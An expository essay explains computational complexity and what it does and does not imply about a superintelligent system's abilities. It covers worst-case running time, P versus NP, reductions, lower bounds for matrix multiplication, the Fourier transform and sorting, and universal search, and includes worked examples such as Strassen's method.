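# Hard problems and hard algorithms: what computational complexity says about the abilities of a superintelligent system

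## Problems, algorithms and what it means for either to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs, and how fast those needs grow with the size of the input. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes use its results to argue for limits on a superintelligent system, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument is usually "X is hard, so no superintelligence can do X". An essay from the venture firm Pebblebed, for example, describes using intractable problems to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape". A LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, instead calls complexity results "mostly irrelevant" to what an AI can do.

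Calling a problem "hard" can mean that every possible method of solving it takes too long. It can also mean that the algorithm people use now takes too long, or that nobody has found a fast method or shown that none exists. The conclusion about superintelligence depends on the problem being hard in the first sense, but the evidence offered is often a slow algorithm or a long record of failure to find a faster one.

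In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Facebook employee who has the full list of who is friends with whom and must find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Trying every group of 300 is infeasible, because even a network of 1,000 people contains more than 10²⁶⁰ of them. Starting with small groups and merging them doesn't seem to work either. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, or whether one exists. The only evidence that none exists is fifty years of failed attempts to find one, which is far from a proof.

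### Measuring how long an algorithm takes

A *problem*, in the technical sense, is a question that applies to every input of a certain kind. "Do these two whole numbers share a divisor larger than 1?" is a problem. The same question about 1,001 and 357 is one *instance* of it. An *algorithm* for the problem is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer on every instance.

Complexity is a property of problems rather than single instances, because any single instance can be solved by a very fast program that prints the stored answer. Complexity theorists who study chess therefore consider n-by-n boards for every n, and their theorems don't directly cover the ordinary 8-by-8 board.

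The common-divisor problem has a slow algorithm and a fast one. The slow one tries every number from 2 up to the smaller of the two and checks whether it divides both. The fast one, Euclid's algorithm, is more than two thousand years old. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and keeps dividing each remainder by the next until the remainder is zero. For 1,001 and 357, the remainders are 287, 70, 7 and 0. The last one before zero, 7, is the largest common divisor, so the answer is yes.

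The difference hardly matters for numbers this small. But for two 100-digit numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, the slow algorithm may have to try close to 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Euclid's algorithm needs at most about 500 divisions, because the number of remainders is at most about five times the number of digits (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*).

An algorithm's *running time* is the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the size n of the input. The size is the input's written length, so the size of a number is how many digits it has, not its value. A number with only 60 binary digits can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The slow algorithm above takes time proportional to the number's value, so it can take too long even on inputs that fit on a single line.

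What counts as a basic step depends on the *model of computation*, the list of operations an algorithm may use. The standard choice is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The choice of model usually has a limited effect on running time. A Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer with random-access memory, at worst raising the running time to roughly the cube of the original. Quantum computers may be an exception.

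Inputs of the same size can take very different times, so theorists need a convention. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of that problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, uses the usual one, which is the *worst case*. If t(x) is the number of steps an algorithm takes on input x, its running time is

T(n) = the largest t(x) among all inputs x of length n.

An algorithm therefore counts as slow if it is slow on one input of each size, even if it is quick on all the others.

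Exact step counts are tedious to work out and vary between machines, so theorists compare growth rates instead. A running time T(n) is *O(f(n))*, read "big-O of f(n)", if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. This is an upper bound on growth. The lower bound is *Ω(f(n))*, "big-Omega of f(n)", which means that T(n) ≥ c·f(n) from some point on, for some constant c > 0. For example, suppose T(n) = 3n² + 50n. Once n reaches 50, 50n is at most n², so T(n) is at most 4n² and the running time is O(n²). T(n) is also at least 3n², so it is Ω(n²). Ignoring constant factors can mislead on small inputs. For example, n³/1000 has a higher growth rate than n², but it is smaller until n reaches 1,000.

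A running time is *polynomial* if it is O(nᵏ) for some fixed k, and *exponential* if it multiplies by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one, as 2ⁿ does. As n grows, the constants soon stop affecting which of the two is larger.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

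At a billion steps per second, 2⁵⁰ steps take about 13 days and 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle inputs ten times as long in the same period. If the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine can handle inputs only about ten units longer, such as 60 instead of 50.

For this reason theorists use polynomial time as their formal stand-in for "efficient", as Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in the 1960s. But some polynomial-time algorithms are too slow to use. Cook points out that nobody could ever run a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps, even for n = 10. Fortnow's Facebook puzzle is another example. With the group size fixed at 300, trying every group takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical (the formal version of the problem avoids this by making the group size part of the input).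 Conversely, 2 to the power 0.000001n is exponential, but equals only 2 at n = 1,000,000. Cook defends the definition on the grounds that such cases are rare among natural problems, where polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be usable.

### From the algorithm to the problem

Running time is a property of an algorithm. *Problem complexity* is the growth in time that the best possible algorithm needs, whether or not anyone has found it. The running time of any algorithm that solves the problem is an *upper bound* on the problem's complexity, since the best algorithm must be at least as fast. Euclid's algorithm, for example, gives a good upper bound for finding greatest common divisors.

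A slow algorithm also gives an upper bound, but a weak one. Trying every candidate divisor proves that the common-divisor problem needs at most exponential time in the number of digits. That bound doesn't settle whether the problem is hard, and in fact it is easy. Someone who knew only the slow method and concluded that the common divisors of large numbers are hard to find would be mistaking a slow algorithm for a hard problem.

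Testing whether a number is prime is a more recent case. It was long unknown whether an algorithm could always do this in polynomial time. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one that does, which they published in 2004. Finding the algorithm did not change the complexity of the problem.

Showing that a problem is hard requires a *lower bound*, a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of time. Some lower bounds are easy to prove. If the answer can depend on every symbol of the input, an algorithm has to read all n of them, so its running time is Ω(n). Proving a much stronger bound requires reasoning about algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates this with neural networks. To prove that no efficient algorithm finds large groups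 of mutual friends, one would have to show that every possible setting of a network's weights fails, and then do the same for the infinitely many other efficient algorithms. A superintelligent system might find a method that people have missed, and only a lower bound can rule that out in advance.

### Search, P and NP

The slow methods so far all use *search*, which here means going through candidate answers, or partial ones, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the input, until one passes a test. The standard example of a problem that seems to need search is *3-SAT*. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Every condition is an "or" of three items, and each item is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every condition true.

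Cook gives a small instance, here with the variables renamed:

(w or x or y) and (not w or x or not y) and (w or not x or z) and (not w or not y or not z)

Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 choices of values. A search might start with all four false, which breaks the first condition, and then move on to the next choice. Each condition fails for exactly two of the 16 choices. The first, for example, fails only when w, x and y are all false, whether z is true or false. One choice breaks both the second and the fourth conditions, so seven choices fail and nine work, and the search will soon find one that works. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, the last figure in the table.

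This formula can be solved more quickly, in one reading and without listing candidates. The item w appears in the first and third conditions, and "not y" appears in the second and fourth, so setting w true and y false satisfies every condition, whatever x and z are. But this shortcut depends on the particular formula, and nobody knows of a method that solves every formula in time polynomial in its length.

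Checking a proposed answer is easy. Given values for the variables, anyone can go through the conditions one by one and confirm that each holds. Likewise, given 300 names, anyone can check whether all 44,850 pairs are friends. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A proof is short if its length is polynomial in the length of the input. For 3-SAT, the proof is the list of values. A "no" has no equally obvious short proof, since proving it seems to require ruling out every choice.

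NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and a problem in NP isn't necessarily hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem from scratch. *P versus NP* is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that some algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

We lose little by considering only yes-or-no questions. A fast algorithm that only decides whether a formula has a solution can also be used to find one. We set the first variable to true and ask whether the rest of the formula still has a solution. If it doesn't, we set that variable to false. We then repeat this for each remaining variable. Finding values for all the variables in a 100-variable formula takes about a hundred questions.

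### Reductions and NP-completeness

Theorists use *reductions* to compare problems in NP, which can look very different from each other. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Given a fast algorithm for B, we can therefore solve A quickly by translating each instance and running that algorithm on the result. So if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either.

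A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a problem about groups of mutual friends. For the formula above, imagine twelve people, one for each item in each condition. Two people are friends if they come from different conditions and their items don't contradict each other, as w and "not w" would. The problem is to find four people who are all friends with each other. Such a group must contain one person from each condition, and their items can all be true together, so the group gives a solution to the formula. The two people for w (first and third conditions) and the two for "not y" (second and fourth) form such a group. If a formula has no solution, no such group exists. A fast way to find groups of friends would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

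To show that scheduling is hard, one has to translate 3-SAT into scheduling. Translating scheduling into 3-SAT, which is an easy mistake to make, does not show that scheduling is hard, because every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, including the easy ones.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, though it isn't obvious that any such problem should exist. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time checker, and Cook wrote out the checker's whole computation as a formula, with the unknown proof as variables. The formula has a solution exactly when the checker would accept some proof. A year later Richard Karp used reductions to show that some twenty other natural problems are NP-complete, and at least tens of thousands are now known. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would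 give one for every problem in NP.

An NP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance exactly, unless P = NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. AI systems overturned other hardness conjectures in autumn 2026, including one about 3-SAT that Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But on December 3, 2026, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that P versus NP "remains an open question".

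An answer to P versus NP wouldn't settle every practical question either. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Or P and NP might differ while existing software copes perfectly well with the instances people care about. So a reader who meets the claim "X is hard, so no superintelligence can do X" has several things to check, in this order:

1. What has anyone proved about the problem itself, as opposed to the algorithms now in use?
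2. Does the proof cover every algorithm, or only one family of them?
3. Does the problem have some structure that lets an algorithm avoid search?
4. Which inputs does the task involve, and how exact does the answer have to be?
5. How much of the search has someone, or something, already done in advance?
6. If the hardness rests on a conjecture, how good is the evidence for it?
7. What forecast about a superintelligent system do the answers support?

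## Finding what has been proved about the problem itself

We know a problem's complexity when the best upper bound on it matches the best lower bound. Any gap between the bounds measures what people have yet to find out, and someone may narrow it by finding a faster algorithm or proving a stronger lower bound.

The lower bound is usually weaker than the upper bound. Often the best known lower bound is just the time an algorithm needs to read its input or write its answer. This was true of matrix multiplication for 57 years, and most guesses about its eventual complexity were wrong.

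### Matrix multiplication from above

A matrix is a table of numbers. We get each entry of the product of two n-by-n matrices by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

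Each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so this schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Theorists write ω (omega) for the smallest exponent such that about n^ω arithmetic operations are enough, allowing for an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that ω can't be below 2, because any algorithm has to output n² entries.

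In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Call the rows of the first matrix (a, b) and (c, d), and those of the second (e, f) and (g, h). Strassen's method computes these seven products:

| Product | In the example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
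| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give all four entries:

- top left: m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
- top right: m₃ + m₅ = 22
- bottom left: m₂ + m₄ = 43
- bottom right: m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

For a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions, where the schoolbook method needs four. Davie and Stothers (2013) explain in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication* that the gain comes from applying the trick recursively. The formulas never swap the order of two factors, so the letters in them can stand for blocks of numbers. We can cut each 1,024-by-1,024 matrix into four 512-by-512 blocks and use seven block multiplications instead of eight. We then split each of those multiplications in the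 same way. After ten halvings the blocks are single numbers, and we have done 7¹⁰ multiplications instead of 8¹⁰.

In general, this takes n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.807. Adding two matrices takes only n² steps, and the total number of additions across all levels of the recursion grows with the same exponent as the multiplications.

The same reasoning works for any block size. If someone can multiply v-by-v matrices of blocks with r products, the exponent is at most log_v r. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that 2-by-2 matrices need seven multiplications, so further progress had to come from larger blocks or less direct methods. In 1986 Strassen introduced one such method, the laser method, and used it to lower the exponent to 2.48, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Don Coppersmith and Winograd reached about 2.376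 in 1990. Over the next 36 years, the exponent fell by less than 0.005. Davie and Stothers got to 2.37369, Alman and Vassilevska Williams got to 2.37286, and the record in the summer of 2026 was 2.371177.

The bound then fell by 0.12 in a few weeks. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that the AI company OpenAI released a bound of 2.258 in September 2026 and one of 9/4, or 2.25, in October. The new proof started from the multiplication of polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z²) rather than refining the laser method. It established the exponent without constructing the algorithms that achieve it, but later that month *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm.

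The central trick in Pass's version is short. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by eleven others, P₁ to P₁₁. We multiply A by the ten differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, up to P₁₀ − zP₁₁. Then we shift the results by successive powers of z and add them up. Nearly everything cancels:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … + (z⁹AP₁₀ − z¹⁰AP₁₁) = AP₁ − z¹⁰AP₁₁

If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ uses only low powers of z and the other term uses only high ones, so we can read off AP₁ directly. We already know AP₁ − zAP₂, so we can then find AP₂ and the remaining products one at a time, which gives us eleven products from ten multiplications.

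That alone saves nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the polynomials they replace. But there are unused powers of z between the two remaining terms, and Pass fits part of a twelfth product into the gap. Repeating this in many variables, and in all three dimensions of the matrix product, turns the small profit into an identity like Strassen's for much larger blocks. If each group uses c multiplications, the method can reach any exponent above

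(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which would already have beaten the old record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are far too large for practical use.

### Matrix multiplication from below

The lower bound had barely moved. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the strongest results were of the form 2.5n². Since a constant factor doesn't change the exponent, nobody had proved that ω was greater than 2.

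The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that over the decades he often heard colleagues "express extreme confidence that ω=2". He was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument on either side.

After the October result, two papers extended the upper bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations: *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026). The second paper also proves that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4. That limit applies to only one method. The laser method had also got stuck, at 2.37, before a different approach went past it.

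On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no method gets below 9/4. In Maier's account, the proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress a certain kind of computing network, built to test whether the items in a list are all different. But a separate lower bound limits how small these networks can get, and repeated compression would eventually break that limit, so the algorithm can't exist. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how an outside project rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two different checking programs.

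So ω is exactly 9/4. The table compares what the different exponents mean for n = 1,024.

| Exponent | Multiplications at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| 3 (schoolbook) | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion |
| about 2.807 (Strassen) | 7¹⁰, about 282 million |
| 9/4 (the true exponent) | 2^22.5, about 5.9 million |
| 2 (the value many expected) | 2²⁰, about 1.05 million |

The figures for the schoolbook method and for Strassen's are exact counts. The other two ignore constant factors, and at this size Pass's algorithm would need vastly more than 5.9 million multiplications. The new lower bound has an explicit constant. Any arithmetic circuit, meaning a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, however many additions it uses. For n = 1,024 that is about 2.97 million. The best possible count for matrices of this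 size is therefore between about 3 million and 282 million, even though theorists now know the exponent exactly.

This makes some claims about a superintelligent system easy to judge. A prediction that it will find an arithmetic circuit with exponent 2.1 contradicts a theorem, but no theorem rules out its multiplying 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with a tenth of Strassen's multiplications. The best researchers had been stuck at about n^2.37 steps for decades, but anyone who argued from this in early 2026 that matrix multiplication must take that many steps would have been proved wrong by October.

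### The Fourier transform and spanning trees

Two other gaps closed in the same week. The *Fourier transform* takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and computes how much of each frequency the signal contains. Each of the N outputs is a weighted sum of all N inputs, so the direct method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results. This takes about N log N steps, which for a million samples is roughly 20 million instead of a trillion.

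Nobody knew whether the factor of log N was necessary. Any algorithm needs about N steps to handle the data. In 2014, *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* still described this as the only lower bound available without very strong assumptions about the model of computation. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that N log N steps are necessary, for example, but only for algorithms that never multiply by a constant larger than 1 in absolute value.

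The upper bound began to fall in autumn 2026, at first by tiny amounts. In November, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) lowered the exponent of the logarithm by six billionths, giving a bound of N(log N)^0.99698. Then, on November 24, OpenAI released matching upper and lower bounds. About N(log N)^(1/2) operations are enough, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent of the logarithm, and no algorithm in the same model can do better.

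The model is the *linear circuit*, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two already available values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. The algorithm starts with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that can be built from log N simple operations. When the algorithm processes many inputs together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial predicts almost all of the results, and its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operations. The algorithm then corrects the few wrong values separately.

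The practical gain is small, as Maier points out. With a million samples, the new bound replaces a factor of roughly 20 with its square root, roughly 4.5. At best, that cuts the number of steps to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was, and constant factors could cancel the reduction. Actual running times also depend heavily on moving data in memory, which the model leaves out.

The gap for *minimum spanning trees* was much narrower. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network, such as the cheapest way to lay cable between a group of towns. One simple method sorts the links by cost and goes through them from the cheapest up, keeping each one unless it would close a loop. Sorting n links takes about n log n steps. An obvious lower bound is n, because any algorithm has to look at every link.

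By 2026, the best algorithm for minimum spanning tree that used no random choices took about n·α(n) steps, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The function α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A linear-time algorithm existed, but it used random choices. Aaronson describes removing the α(n) factor without random choices as "a huge open problem for decades". Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed it on November 23, 2026, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, whose work they checked and simplified.

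In this case the obvious lower bound turned out to be the true complexity, as many people had expected for matrix multiplication. Before the proofs, nothing about the two problems made it clear whether the obvious bound would be the true one for either.

### Proving that a problem needs exponential time

All of these bounds are polynomial, so none of them shows that a problem is infeasible. To support the claim that no superintelligence could solve a problem, we need a lower bound that grows much faster. Such bounds exist, and they don't depend on unproved conjectures.

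The basic tool is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Roughly, algorithms can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof constructs a program D whose answer differs from that of every fast program on at least one input. D takes the text of a program p as input and runs p on that same text for up to n³ steps, where n is the length of the text. If p answers "yes" within that time, D answers "no". Otherwise, D answers "yes".

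D takes somewhat more than n³ steps, since it also has to keep track of p's progress. Suppose a program F gives the same answer as D on every input but always finishes within n² steps. We give both programs the text of F as input. F finishes within n³ steps, so D obtains F's answer and gives the opposite one. This contradicts our assumption, so no such F exists. If F takes 50n² steps instead, we can pad its text with blank lines until n³ is larger than 50n², and the same argument works.

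The argument holds however F works and whoever wrote it, so it also applies to programs that a superintelligent system might write. With 2ⁿ in place of n³, the same construction gives a problem that algorithms can solve in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Even a small increase in the time limit lets algorithms solve more problems. For Turing machines with several tapes, any time limit that grows faster than T(n) log T(n), apart from some oddly behaved ones, allows algorithms to solve some problem that they can't solve in time T(n). This result of Stearns and F. C. Hennie is still the tightest known, according to Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026).

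Building something that differs from every item on a list is called *diagonalization*. Aaronson notes that it is also the last step in proving the November 2026 lower bounds for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix.

D's problem is contrived, but reductions can show that problems people care about are at least as hard. The best-known example is chess on an n-by-n board. An instance is a position with one king on each side and any number of other pieces, and the question is whether White can force a win. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any instance of any problem solvable in exponential time into such a position, with only a polynomial increase in size. A polynomial-time algorithm for n-by-n chess would therefore solve all of those problems in polynomial time, including the exponential version of D's problem, and the time hierarchy theorem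 rules that out.

The upper bound is exponential as well. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements of the board, and an algorithm can work backwards from the checkmates through all the arrangements. The theorem assumes there is no fifty-move rule, which makes the game a draw after a long stretch without a capture or pawn move. With a rule of that kind, games can't last long enough for the translation to work.

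It is a theorem that no superintelligence can find a polynomial-time algorithm for n-by-n chess that is right about every position on every size of board. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary 8-by-8 game. Nobody has found a similar translation for 3-SAT, so its hardness, like that of many everyday problems, is still a conjecture.

### When there is no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best algorithm, so we can't always define a problem's complexity as the running time of its best algorithm, as we have so far. His *speedup theorem* implies that there is a yes-or-no problem such that for every algorithm that solves it in time T(n), another solves it in time log T(n) or less on all large enough inputs. The second algorithm can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

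This is possible because the running times in Blum's problem are so large that repeatedly taking logarithms never brings them down to almost nothing, as it soon would with any ordinary running time. They are roughly towers of exponents, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, that get taller as n grows. One algorithm might need a tower about n levels high, the next n − 1 levels, the next n − 2, and there is no last algorithm in the series.

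Blum used a diagonal argument to construct a problem with this property, and nobody has found a natural problem that behaves this way. A milder version does occur in practice. Pass's result for matrix multiplication is a series of algorithms, one for every exponent above 9/4, rather than a single best one. In such cases it is safer to talk about bounds than about "the best algorithm", because we can still ask whether any algorithm runs within a given time.

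For a large class of problems, on the other hand, someone has already written down an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. These are the problems of finding an answer that is easy to check, such as values that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Leonid Levin described the algorithm, now called *universal search*, in 1973. It runs every possible program at once:

1. List all programs, and give each one a share of the computing time. A program that is L bits long gets about 1/2^L of the steps. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the shares add up to no more than the whole.
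2. Whenever a program stops and prints something, check whether it is a correct answer.
3. Stop as soon as an answer passes the check.

Most of the programs print wrong answers or run forever, but this does no harm, because the check rejects every wrong answer. Suppose the best program for 3-SAT is L bits long and solves a certain formula in t steps. Universal search will reach the same answer after about 2^L × (t + the time to check it) steps. The factor 2^L is the same for every formula, however long, so the running time of universal search grows no faster than that of the best program plus the checking. For problems of this kind, endless speedups like Blum's can therefore occur only below the time it takes to check an answer.

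If P = NP, some program finds solutions to 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, and so universal search does too. We can already write universal search in a few lines of code, but nobody knows whether its running time on formulas that have a solution is polynomial or exponential. (On formulas without one, the simple version never stops.) So we have an essentially optimal algorithm and still don't know how hard the problem is.

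The constant makes universal search useless in practice. A program of 1,000 bits is very short, about the length of 125 characters of text, but the factor 2^1000 is about 10³⁰¹. Even if the best program were only 100 bits long, universal search running at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years to carry out one step of it.

The factor of 2^L comes from not knowing which program is the good one. A person or an AI system that works out the right program by reasoning, as Strassen did with his seven products, avoids it. A superintelligent system could therefore improve on universal search by at most a constant factor, but a constant like 10³⁰¹ is large enough to allow any practical improvement anyone could want.

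## Checking whether a hardness proof covers every algorithm or one family

The time hierarchy theorem covers every possible program, but most lower bounds cover less. For example, OpenAI's bound for matrix multiplication applies only to arithmetic circuits. Computational Complexity points out that nobody has proved it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates that work on single bits. The bloggers expect the same bound to hold there, but until someone proves it, a method that manipulates the bits directly might still multiply matrices in about n² steps.

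The restriction usually comes right after "any" or "every" in the theorem, as in "any comparison sort" or "every resolution proof", and it is easy to leave out of a summary. Once we find it, we can ask which operations it rules out and whether a real system could use them.

Another useful check is whether the same family of algorithms fails on a problem known to be easy. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that networks with only "and" and "or" gates need more than polynomially many gates to detect large groups of mutual friends. An extra friendship cannot destroy such a group, so it wasn't obvious that "not" gates would help much. Aaronson (2017) recounts in *P ?= NP* that for some months this looked like a possible route to proving P ≠ NP. Then Razborov showed that the same networks also need more than polynomially many gates for matching, the problem of pairing off as many people as possible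 with a friend. Matching has a polynomial-time algorithm, so the bounds reflected the weakness of networks without "not" gates.

### Sorting with and without comparisons

A *comparison sort* puts a list in order using only questions of the form "is this item larger than that one?". We can work out how many questions it needs without knowing anything else about it.

A list of n different items can be in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each question has two possible answers, so k questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The algorithm has to treat every order differently, so 2ᵏ must be at least n!, which means k must be at least log₂(n!). Three items, for example, have six possible orders. Two questions distinguish only four, so some orders need a third question.

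At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2). It follows that log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) × log₂(n/2), which is Ω(n log n). For a million items, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons for a list that long, so no algorithm in this family can improve on it by much.

*Radix sort* doesn't compare items. Suppose the items are a million 32-bit integers, each made of four bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so radix sort sets up 256 buckets and places each number in the bucket for its last byte. It then collects the numbers, bucket by bucket, and repeats the process for the other bytes, from right to left. Numbers that land in the same bucket keep their earlier order, so the whole list is sorted after the pass for the first byte.

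With two decimal digits instead of four bytes, the pass for the last digit turns the list 31, 12, 32, 11 into 31, 11, 12, 32. The pass for the first digit then gives 11, 12, 31, 32.

Radix sort makes 4 million placements in four passes over a million integers, while the lower bound for comparison sorts is about 18.5 million comparisons. Placements and comparisons are different kinds of step, so their ratio doesn't measure how much faster radix sort runs. But the example shows that the n log n bound doesn't apply to every method of sorting integers.

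The counting argument still holds for radix sort. A placement has 256 possible outcomes, compared with two for a comparison, so k placements can distinguish at most 256ᵏ orders. That gives a lower bound of about 2.3 million placements, and radix sort makes at least that many.

Whether the comparison bound applies to a task depends on what the items are. If we want to rank a million wines and can only ask a taster which of two is better, there are no bytes to look at. A superintelligent system with no other information about the taster's preferences would need at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. If it could predict those preferences from a chemical analysis, the bound would no longer apply.

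### Pigeonhole formulas

A common way to prove that a 3-SAT formula has no solution is *resolution*, which repeatedly combines two conditions into a new one. From "x or y" and "not x or z" we can derive "y or z", because y must be true if x is false, and z must be true if x is true. If this process gives us both "x" and "not x", the formula has no solution. Every formula without a solution has a resolution proof, but the proof may be very long.

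The best-known formulas that have only long resolution proofs describe n + 1 pigeons and n holes. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has a variable, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. The conditions require every pigeon to sit in some hole and forbid any two pigeons to share one. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables, 4,221 conditions and no solution.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle needs 2^Ω(n) steps, where n is the number of holes. *Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (2008) notes that proofs of about 2ⁿ × n² steps exist, so the minimum length is not far above Haken's bound. By that formula, the known proof takes about 420 million steps for 20 holes and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ for 50. Aaronson attributes the difficulty to the fact that resolution can only reason locally. It can try placing individual pigeons, but it cannot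 refer to the total number of pigeons.

Haken's theorem matters for practical software because most modern SAT solvers (programs that look for solutions to such formulas) use *clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for a variable and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new condition that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, then backtracks. Each recorded condition follows from earlier ones by resolution. So if the solver concludes that a formula has no solution, we can extract a resolution proof from the record of its run, and the run can't be much shorter than the shortest such proof. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) states that these solvers "can never beat resolution lower bounds".

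The exponential lower bound for pigeonhole formulas holds even if the solver makes every guess perfectly. A superintelligent system that only improved the guesses would therefore still need exponential time on these formulas.

But a person can settle the question in one line by counting. If no two pigeons share a hole, n + 1 pigeons need n + 1 holes, and there are only n. Haken's theorem doesn't apply to this argument because counting is not a resolution step.

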